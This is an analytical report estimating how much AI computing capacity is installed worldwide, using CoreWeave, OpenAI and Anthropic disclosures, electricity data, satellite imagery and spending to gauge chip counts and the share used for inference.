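Epoch AI studied how long developers used chips to train frontier models. For the five designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and its last use in frontier training was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for all designs was 2.7 years. Chips can stay in service long after that, because those too slow for the largest training runs can still run inference or train smaller models.

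Cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. This period, called the useful life, is an estimate of how long the equipment will earn money. An owner can switch a server off earlier or keep it running after its value in the accounts has reached zero.

The exact lifespan of chips matters little for now because the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year, the stock three years ago was 1/27 of today's, so chips more than three years old are at most about 4% of the total. At 2.5-fold growth the limit is 6%. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, the limit would be 30%, and the estimates would need a model of when chips are retired.

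Scrapping every AI chip Nvidia sold in the fiscal year to January 2023 would cut the world total for the end of 2025 by less than 2%, according to a rough estimate based on the company's accounts. Its compute revenue that year was $11.3 billion, and its main product was the A100. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud and dividing by about $12,200 a chip gives 900,000 A100s. Each performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.32 H100e, for a total of about 280,000 H100e. Some of the revenue came from H100s, but even if all of it had, the total would be only about 370,000 H100e.

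Early retirement of Hopper chips would matter far more, because Nvidia sold about 4 million of them outside China, a fifth of the world total. Owners who are short of power have a reason to consider retiring them early, because newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's power estimates for CoreWeave imply that one megawatt supports about 680 H100s or 480 B200s, and the B200s provide 1,200 H100e. Replacing the older chips would therefore raise a site's computing power by three-quarters. Epoch AI nonetheless assumes that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older chips is strong. CoreWeave's price rises support that assumption.

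### CoreWeave, worked through

CoreWeave is a listed company that does little except rent out AI chips, so it publishes more about its fleet than most owners do. According to the filing for its 2025 stock-market listing, it had 17,000 GPUs and 10 MW of power capacity at the end of 2022, 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024.

CoreWeave therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of these GPUs must have been H100s and H200s, because Hopper made up 95% of the units Nvidia sold that year and CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwell until early 2025. Each GPU draws up to 700 watts, and the rest goes to other server parts and to equipment such as network switches. Epoch AI checked the figure by adding 14% for equipment outside the server to an H100 server's 1,275 watts per GPU, which gives 1,454 watts. The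 close match also suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power, since a figure that included cooling would be higher.

For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which was 420, 470, 590 and 850 MW at the end of the four quarters. To convert the 490 MW added that year into chips, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold outside China, with a lag of one quarter in the first half of the year, 0.8 quarters in the third quarter and 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) in the fourth. It also assumed 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300. These assumptions give about 247,000 new GPUs and a total of 497,000. The total is equivalent to 781,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

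Epoch AI's range is narrow because it assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. The total would be about 580,000 H100e if all 490 MW had gone to H100s, and about 840,000 if it had all gone to B200s. Neither extreme is likely, but a modestly larger share of Blackwell chips than assumed would put the true figure above the range.

Epoch AI checked the result in two ways, first against CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch assumed that H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell chips for $3, that customers pay for 80% of the available hours, and that new chips come into service evenly through each quarter. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 (interval $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion). CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion.

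The modelled revenue agrees well with CoreWeave's accounts, but most of it comes from chips that CoreWeave had disclosed. The roughly 249,000 GPUs that Epoch AI counts at the start of the year account for $3.5 billion. The chips that Epoch AI had to estimate account for the other $1.4 billion, compared with $1.6 billion in the accounts. The test is therefore much weaker evidence for the estimate of 2025 additions than the totals suggest.

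The second check compares CoreWeave with OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI estimates 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power, or 864 per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate. But more than half of CoreWeave's GPUs were older chips, which deliver less computing per megawatt than Abilene's Blackwell chips. Applying the ratio only to the 490 MW added in 2025 lowers CoreWeave's total to about 670,000 H100e, 14% below the main estimate. The gap may exist because Abilene had power that its chips were not yet using, or because Epoch AI's wattages for Blackwell are too low.

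CoreWeave probably also owned chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI assumes it had already bought the chips it would install in the first five weeks of 2026, which raises its stock to 852,000 H100e and means about 8% of its computing power was not yet running. The 8% follows from that assumption, so it is not independent evidence of how many chips were idle. (Epoch AI describes the extra stock as 79,000 GPUs, but its GPU totals rise by only about 23,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.)

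According to its 2026 reports, CoreWeave had more than 1,700 MW in use at the end of September, a level it had originally expected to reach in December. If the additional 850 MW all went to B200s and B300s, the company has roughly 376,000 to 409,000 more GPUs, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

| Date | Power in use | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 (disclosed) | about 50,000 |
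| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 (disclosed) | about 250,000 |
| End of 2025 | 850 MW | 497,000 (estimated) | 781,000 |
| End of September 2026 | over 1,700 MW | about 890,000 (estimated) | 1.7 to 1.8 million |

At Abilene's ratio, the 2026 additions would come to only 730,000 H100e, and the total to about 1.5 million.

The revenue check can be repeated for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's totals imply that CoreWeave had about 190,000 Blackwell GPUs and 308,000 Hoppers at the end of 2025. Its power in use averaged about 1,600 MW over the quarter, which implies roughly 345,000 more Blackwells. At the same prices and the same 80%, this fleet would have earned $3.9 billion. CoreWeave reported $3.66 billion, about 7% less. The price rises should have pushed revenue above the estimate, although they would not affect contracts signed earlier, and CoreWeave has a contract backlog of $132.5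 billion.

Part of the shortfall may be chips that were switched on but had not yet started to earn. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives revenue of $8.3 billion for the first nine months, which makes it possible to work out each quarter's revenue. Annualised revenue per megawatt in use was about $9.0 million in the first quarter, $8.3 million in the second and $9.2 million in the third. The dip came in the second quarter, when CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW. The short seller Jim Chanos noted that the third-quarter figure was lower than a year earlier, which he sees as a sign of weak economics. For a count of chips, these figures suggest that power in use can rise before the chips enter paid service.

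### Announced clusters

Press announcements give a very different picture. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists large Nvidia clusters that were deployed, being installed or announced by 1 July 2026. It counts 100,128 Grace Blackwell GPUs deployed, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so just under 5% of these GPUs were in service. The largest projects include up to 600,000 GPUs for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, a target of 450,000 at Abilene and 260,000 for a national programme in South Korea.

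That 5% is the share of publicised projects that Air Street Press could confirm as finished, not the share of Blackwell chips that are running. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, but nine months later the index listed only 120,000 as deployed, including 20,000 in standalone systems. Its coverage of Hopper chips is better but still low, with about 461,000 listed as deployed out of 4 million sold. Air Street Press relies on public disclosures and does not estimate the size of undisclosed cloud fleets, so most hyperscaler chips are missing.

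The two sources also disagree about whether particular chips are running. Air Street Press lists about 110,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus 2 as still under installation in July 2026. Epoch AI's figures for xAI imply that about 250,000 H100e, or 100,000 Blackwells, were already operating there at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's March 2026 estimate for Abilene is equivalent to about 200,000 Blackwells, twice the number of Grace Blackwell GPUs that Air Street Press counts as deployed worldwide.

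Announcements still show how far plans run ahead of construction. OpenAI had contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity by mid-2026, according to Air Street Press, and had 1.9 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2025. Contracts of this size take years to deliver, and the developer may shrink or cancel them. Adding announced clusters to the installed base would count chips that don't exist yet.

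### Utilisation

A chip in service is not always busy. Utilisation can mean the share of hours a customer pays for the chip, or the share of its peak speed that it reaches while working.

The 80% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave is of the first kind. CoreWeave's revenue tests this figure only indirectly, because revenue also depends on the number of chips and their price. At Epoch AI's prices, revenue fits a utilisation of about 83% in 2025 and about 75% in the third quarter of 2026. If the true prices were 10% lower, the 2025 figure would be about 92%. Revenue also includes payments for chips that customers on long contracts may leave idle.

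In Epoch AI's model of inference, chips run at about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed. A fleet that customers rent 80% of the time, and that runs at 65% of peak while rented, does about half the arithmetic its H100e total implies.

Even the indirect test doesn't work for chips that companies use themselves. When Google or Meta runs recommendation systems on its own hardware, there is no rental revenue from which to estimate how busy the chips are.

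## What do electricity use and data-centre records show?

Analysts can also estimate computing power from electricity. Companies sometimes disclose megawatts when they won't disclose how many chips they have, and much of a data centre's power and cooling equipment is visible from outside the building. Analysts need to know how much power each chip needs, and the estimate can easily be wrong when a source doesn't say which kind of power it means.

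### From megawatts to chips

Facility power is everything a data centre can draw at once. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, and the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. The estimate then takes three steps:

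- IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
- chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)
- H100e = chips × H100e per chip

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's other processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead factor, usually 1.14, accounts for equipment outside the server. The table uses the server wattages in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

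| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200 systems) | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300 systems) | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | about 2.5 | about 1,130 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | not given | 871 W | 0.66 | 750 |

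Google's TPUs average about 1,010 H100e per megawatt across the fleet. The H100 figure is close to the 1,472 watts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's filings. It also fits xAI's Colossus data centre, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the power requirement of Colossus at that time at about 300 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip.

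A megawatt of GB200 systems provides about 3.6 times as much computing power as a megawatt of A100s, so the accuracy of an estimate based on electrical power depends on how well the analyst knows which chips a site uses. When Epoch AI doesn't know, it infers the chips from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. Its power-based estimates therefore depend partly on the sales count.

### One site, worked through

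OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings that house chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building's IT power at 103 MW. At 2,090 watts per GPU, that is enough for about 49,000 B200s per building, or 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 127,000 H100e. For facility power, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

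Four buildings therefore have 412 MW of IT power, 588 MW of facility power and 509,000 H100e. That is 1,235 H100e per megawatt of IT power, or about 865 per megawatt of facility power. CoreWeave appears to report IT power, so the higher ratio is the right one for its fleet. The comparison that made the fleet look too large used the lower ratio because it treated Abilene's 590 MW as IT power.

With that correction, the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 would hold 605,000 H100e, for a total of about 855,000. This is 9% above Epoch AI's main estimate, whereas the wrong ratio gave a total 14% below it. Some overshoot is expected because CoreWeave was still installing Hopper chips in 2025, while Abilene has only Blackwells. The 850 MW added in 2026 would hold another 1.05 million, bringing the total to about 1.9 million, slightly above the 1.7 to 1.8 million estimated from chip wattages.

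The dates for Abilene have changed too. In March 2026 four buildings there looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked beside the newer two. In April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI now puts the site's March capacity at 255,000 H100 equivalents, or about 100,000 Blackwells, which is half its earlier figure.

It estimates that the third and fourth buildings began operating around 23 May. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, disagrees in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), citing a press release from the site's developer, Crusoe, as evidence that the two buildings were still not online in June.

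Oracle has since confirmed the size of the site, but not those dates. In September it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity", or 103 MW each. Epoch AI counts all eight as running from 1 November 2026, with 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e. Oracle gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI inferred their dates from how long the third building took.

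### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

The same conversion works for a whole company if it discloses its power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. It does not specify whether these figures are for IT power or facility power.

Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that the figure refers to IT power. After allowing for rounding and small errors in the figure, it estimates a median of 1,950 MW. It then assumes that each year's new capacity went to the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The ratio of about 890 H100e per megawatt lies between Hopper's and Blackwell's, as expected for a fleet containing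 both.

The second estimate starts from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing so fast, the 2025 total understates the rate in December. If spending grew steadily at 2.4-fold a year, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of December. Epoch AI uses rental prices to convert a year-end rate like this into chips, and estimates 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Long contracts in 2025 cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, on Epoch AI's reading of SemiAnalysis surveys. At $1.45, the midpoint of that range, $24 billion a year would have rented about 1.9 million H100e.

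The two medians differ by only 6%, and one is based on electricity and the other on cloud bills, so a twofold error in either is unlikely. But the closeness is partly luck, since the same two methods give 384,000 and 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, a gap of about a third. Their agreement also doesn't settle what to count in OpenAI's total, such as whether to include the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models.

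The spending estimate is more useful for deciding whether the 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power. If it is facility power, OpenAI had less IT power and so fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates just over 1 million H100e in that case, which it considers surprisingly low and which is below the spending interval. But the estimate depends on the PUE. A PUE of 1.4 would give about 1,360 MW of IT power and 1.2 million H100e, just inside the interval. The 1.2 typical of hyperscalers would give about 1.4 million, well inside it. OpenAI's spending therefore makes IT power more likely but doesn't rule out facility power.

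Anthropic's capacity looks larger relative to OpenAI's when measured by power than by spending. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure, although it comes from a competitor, and estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100e (842,000 to 1.72 million).

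If Anthropic's spending also grew steadily through the year, it was spending about $10.8 billion a year by December. Renting 1.19 million H100e at that rate would cost about $1.03 per H100e-hour, well below OpenAI's implied price. Anthropic uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Either would narrow the gap, as would an overestimate by OpenAI. Two Amazon campuses that Anthropic is thought to use account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. This is consistent with Epoch AI's total, but about half of that total would have to be elsewhere.

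### The world's electricity

Estimates of data-centre electricity use cover the whole world, so they offer a rough check on the total chip count. The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

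*Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), projects that AI-optimised data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and conventional ones 40% more. These growth rates imply that AI-optimised centres used about 170 TWh of the 485 TWh in 2025 if both rates are exact, or about 140 TWh if the threefold figure was rounded down from 3.3.

The chip count gives a lower figure. The calculation for 2025 runs as follows:

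- **Chips running.** With steady growth in sales and a deployment lag of one quarter, about 5 million H100e were running at the start of 2025 and about 16 million at the end. The average over the year was about 9.5 million.
- **IT power.** At 850 H100e per megawatt, a little below OpenAI's fleet because the average chip was older, this is 11.2 GW.
- **Facility power.** Cooling and losses add about 30%, the average across the sites that Epoch AI tracks, for a total of 14.5 GW.
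- **Electricity.** Epoch AI puts average draw at 60% to 80% of capacity. At 70%, over 8,760 hours, the chips used about 89 TWh.

Varying only the average draw across its range gives a result between about 76 and 102 TWh. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives a wider range for giant data centres, 50% to 80%, and its low end would reduce the result to 64 TWh. Even if every chip had started work the day it was sold and drawn 80% of capacity, the total would be about 134 TWh, slightly below the IEA's range.

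The two estimates agree much better on growth from 2024 to 2025. The same calculation for 2024 gives an average of about 2.6 million H100e running. They used about 30 TWh, at 700 H100e per megawatt, since nearly all the Nvidia chips were then Hoppers or older. The chip count therefore implies an increase of about 60 TWh in 2025, compared with 47 to 57 TWh for a 50% rise to between 140 and 170 TWh.

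So most of the difference between the two estimates already existed in 2024. Part of it presumably comes from equipment that the sales count leaves out. AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers and storage, and some still run accelerators sold before 2022 or made by companies that Epoch AI doesn't track.

A US estimate suggests the same. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, including more than 40 TWh for servers with GPUs. Under the assumptions above, 40 TWh would supply about 3.5 million H100s for a year. But Nvidia sold only about 4 million Hopper chips outside China up to October 2025, two-thirds of them in 2024, so either a lot of older hardware was running in 2023 or the laboratory assumed that GPU servers draw more power than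 they do. The report's projection for all US data centres in 2028 is very wide, at 325 to 580 TWh.

Still, the comparison with electricity use limits how much capacity the sales count can have missed. If AI-focused centres used 170 TWh in 2025, and all of it went to chips like those in the sales data, an average of about 18 million H100e would have been running, roughly twice the sales-based estimate. The true shortfall must be much smaller, because some of that electricity went to other equipment. The two estimates are not fully independent, since the IEA models electricity use from server shipments rather than from meter readings.

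The IEA's projections look low compared with the recent sales trend. Extrapolated sales and a one-quarter lag suggest that about 33 million H100e were running at the end of September 2026. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would have needed about 33 GW of IT power. Over a year they would use about 260 TWh, more than half of what the IEA expects AI-focused centres to use in 2030. The IEA expects shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory to slow construction. For both the 2026 estimate and the IEA's 2030 projection to hold, sales would have to slow considerably or chips would have to wait much longer for power.

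### Satellite images, permits and grid connections

Researchers can study single sites much more closely than the world total. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units on or around the building, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer show individual fans.

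Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity indicates its IT power. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in the building's permit converts to almost the same number.

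Most sites cannot be checked this way. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, the model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those references. Epoch AI expects a typical IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model first gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

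Published figures for the same site can also differ. One version of Epoch AI's list gives 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100e for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and another gives 946 MW and 1.11 million, about a quarter less. The difference also affects Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chip holdings, which uses the same site data.

Permits add details that the images can't show. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list their number and capacity, the planned buildings and the owner. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. According to Cleanview, permit documents for Abilene also show 360 MW of gas turbines on the site. The eight buildings there need about 1,180 MW of facility power, so an estimate based on the new 1 GW substation alone would be too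 low.

More often, grid records overstate what is running. The IEA notes that developers often request larger grid connections than their data centres initially need, then install servers gradually. Some data centres are never built. Uptime Institute expects 51% of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024 to be scaled back or abandoned.

### What the site lists miss

The lists have grown quickly. Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they held 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large US sites, which had about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e delivered by then. By November 2026 the hub listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimated that these held 45% of the world's deployed AI computing power (90% interval 30% to 78%).

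Dividing 15.1 GW by 45% gives a world total of about 34 GW, close to the 33 GW implied by the sales trend. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI calculates the 45% coverage from its own sales data.

The main gap in Epoch AI's data-centre records is small sites. Epoch AI prioritises the largest data centres, and sites under 100 MW get less news coverage and are harder to spot. A 20 MW site can hold more than 9,000 B200s, or about 24,000 H100e, and about forty such sites would match Abilene's capacity. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, many of which contain AI chips.

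Some large buildings are hard to measure too, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious external fans. Many local governments in the United States, where most of the listed sites are, don't publish permits online, and practice varies even more in other countries.

The IEA also uses satellites to track large AI data centres, and estimates that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. SemiAnalysis uses satellite images too, but sells its model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Others would therefore struggle to repeat Epoch AI's readings, which matters if governments want to use such counts to check one another's claims.

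### Reporting rules

Mandatory reporting could cover sites that satellites miss. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year, except those used only for defence or civil protection. A site with about 240 B200s, or roughly 600 H100e, would meet that threshold. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, operators must report data including installed IT power, total energy use, water use and reused heat.

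The list doesn't include the number or type of AI chips, or who rents them. The Commission publishes only national and EU totals and keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The IEA's data file *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) similarly gives installed capacity, PUE and consumption by region. The IEA has called on technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

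Even a regulator who sees each site's report would have to guess at its computing power. A 10 MW data centre filled with GB200 systems holds about 12,000 H100e, and one filled with ordinary servers holds none, but both would report the same IT power.

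## How much of the installed capacity runs inference?

The most often repeated estimate comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which puts inference at a third of all AI computing in 2023, half in 2025 and roughly two-thirds in 2026. Deloitte's footnote cites one article, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chip company SambaNova.

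Liang wrote in January 2025 that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, which gives Deloitte's figure of one-third for inference. He also wrote of "an emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025, which gives the figure of one-half. He offered no data and did not name anyone who held the consensus view. His article doesn't contain the two-thirds figure and predicts only that inference would lead by a growing margin from 2026. Deloitte doesn't explain that figure and may have just continued the series.

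SambaNova sells inference hardware, so Liang had a commercial interest in the forecast. He was also careless with at least one other figure. He wrote that a rack of Nvidia GPUs uses as much as 120 kilowatt-hours a day, but a GB200 rack at full power draws about 132 kilowatts, or nearly 3,200 kilowatt-hours a day.

Deloitte defines inference as using trained models to answer questions and carry out tasks. It cites an estimate that post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first long training run, takes 30 times as much computing as that run. Deloitte describes post-training as a mix of training and inference, but doesn't explain how it counts this work when it splits computing between the two. If the estimate is right, that choice alone could completely change the share counted as inference.

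### Estimates from sales and electricity

Other analysts measure spending. The market research firm Futurum Group estimates in *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) that providers sold $23.1 billion of managed inference and $16.3 billion of training services in 2025. Inference therefore made up 58.6% of this market, up from 26.1% in 2022, and Futurum projects that its share will reach 71.7% in 2030.

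These numbers cover sales of services, but much of the world's training involves no sale, such as when Google trains a model on its own TPUs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 in a category that consists mostly of AI research. That is more than Futurum's whole market for training, although part of it went on staff. Sales figures also include the seller's profit, which can be much larger for inference than for chip rental.

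Electricity is closer to a measure of computing. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts demand for data-centre power at 82.3 GW in 2025, of which 38.3 GW was for non-AI work. McKinsey expects inference demand to grow by 35% a year and to exceed 40% of a total of 219 GW in 2030. Those figures imply about 20 GW of inference in 2025, or roughly 45% of the 44 GW for AI. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* puts non-AI demand at about 63 GW in 2030, so inference would be at least 56% of AI demand by then. That is a much slower shift towards inference than Deloitte's.

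The property firm JLL says in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* that training drove most AI demand in 2025 and that inference could overtake it in 2027. JLL also estimates that AI made up about a quarter of all data-centre workloads in 2025, whereas McKinsey's figures imply more than half. McKinsey's 44 GW is nearly twice what the chips running at the end of 2025 would have needed, so it probably includes a lot besides those chips. Because the two firms' estimates of AI demand differ by a factor of two, neither can settle how that demand splits between training and inference.

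### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

The best evidence comes from developers' computing bills. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending using documents the company had shown investors that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure, which brings research and development to $5 billion and makes inference 26% of the total. Without the doubling, inference would be 31%.

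OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks that spending was significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's. Even if the two amounts had been equal, inference would have made up only 42% of the combined bill.

The split changed quickly, and in 2025 inference took between 49% and 54% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill. The lower figure uses The Information's report of a little over $8 billion in inference costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) calculates the $8.8 billion behind the higher figure from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs. Sevilla and colleagues also use an inference share of 40% to divide up OpenAI's staff costs, but their own dollar figures no longer support it. It may be left over from before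 March 2026, when they raised their estimate of inference costs.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) draws on the prospectus Anthropic published before its planned stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a total that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) also gives. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost at most another $640 million.

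| | Computing bill | Serving users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8bn | $1.8bn | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3bn | $8.0–8.8bn | 49–54% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | at most $1.14bn | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at most $3.02bn | at most 34% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between those two half-years while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power, so it could have sold more inference than it did. Research still took at least two-thirds of its computing bill in that period. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool.

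Inference accounts for almost all of Anthropic's sales, but most of its computing costs go to research. Customers paid $16.3 billion in those six months for output that cost $2.4 billion to produce.

An older argument implies an even split between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained a model on roughly 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much computing as a token in inference, so training and inference used about the same amount. Epoch AI argues that this balance is to be expected if developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. One that uses much more for inference than for training can train a better model that needs less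 computing per answer. But a company that can't get enough chips, and that expects its next model to earn far more than its current one, may give research much more than half of its computing.

### The chips outside the laboratories

Developers that spend most of their computing on research don't rule out a world in which most chips run inference, because those developers use a minority of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together had about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or 38%. The world's share depends on both groups:

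- world inference share = 0.38 × share at the five developers + 0.62 × share everywhere else

OpenAI used about half of its capacity for inference in 2025, and Anthropic probably used a slightly smaller share. Epoch AI suggests, on weak evidence, that DeepMind used about 1 million of its 1.58 million H100e for research, which leaves 37% for inference. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took 40% of all Google's computing, which would leave much less. Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish a split, but Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI spent less on inference than on R&D in 2024. A reasonable estimate for the five together is 40%, with a range of 30% to 50%.

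With 40% of the five developers' capacity running inference, the rest of the world's chips would have to be 56% inference for the global share to reach half, and 83% for it to reach Deloitte's two-thirds. Both are possible. Epoch AI lists the likely users of those chips, including smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and models for images, audio, biology and robotics, but it doesn't attempt a breakdown.

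We can still estimate part of the remainder. Google and Meta use AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta had about 830,000 H100e running outside its AI laboratory at the end of 2025, mostly for recommenders, and that Google had about 740,000 H100e serving neither DeepMind nor cloud customers. Microsoft may have used about 400,000 more to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which is all inference.

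The table gives an inference share for each group. Inference here means running models for users, including free users and people who see recommendations, but not generating outputs for a developer's own research.

| Group | H100e running, end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest developers | 6.1 million | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Recommenders and other internal uses at Google and Meta | 1.6 million | 50% | 75% | 90% |
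| Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models | 0.4 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone else | 7.9 million | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| World | 16 million | 34% | 50% | 70% |

The result depends mostly on the last group, whose three percentages are assumptions. Raising that group's inference share from 30% to 80% adds 25 percentage points to the world share, while the full range for the five developers changes it by less than 8. The last group includes universities, Chinese technology companies, businesses that rent chips by the hour, and governments. None of them publishes anything like Anthropic's accounts.

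### An estimate from the tokens served

At least for language models, dividing the number of tokens served each second by the number one chip can produce in that time gives a separate estimate of how many chips inference needs.

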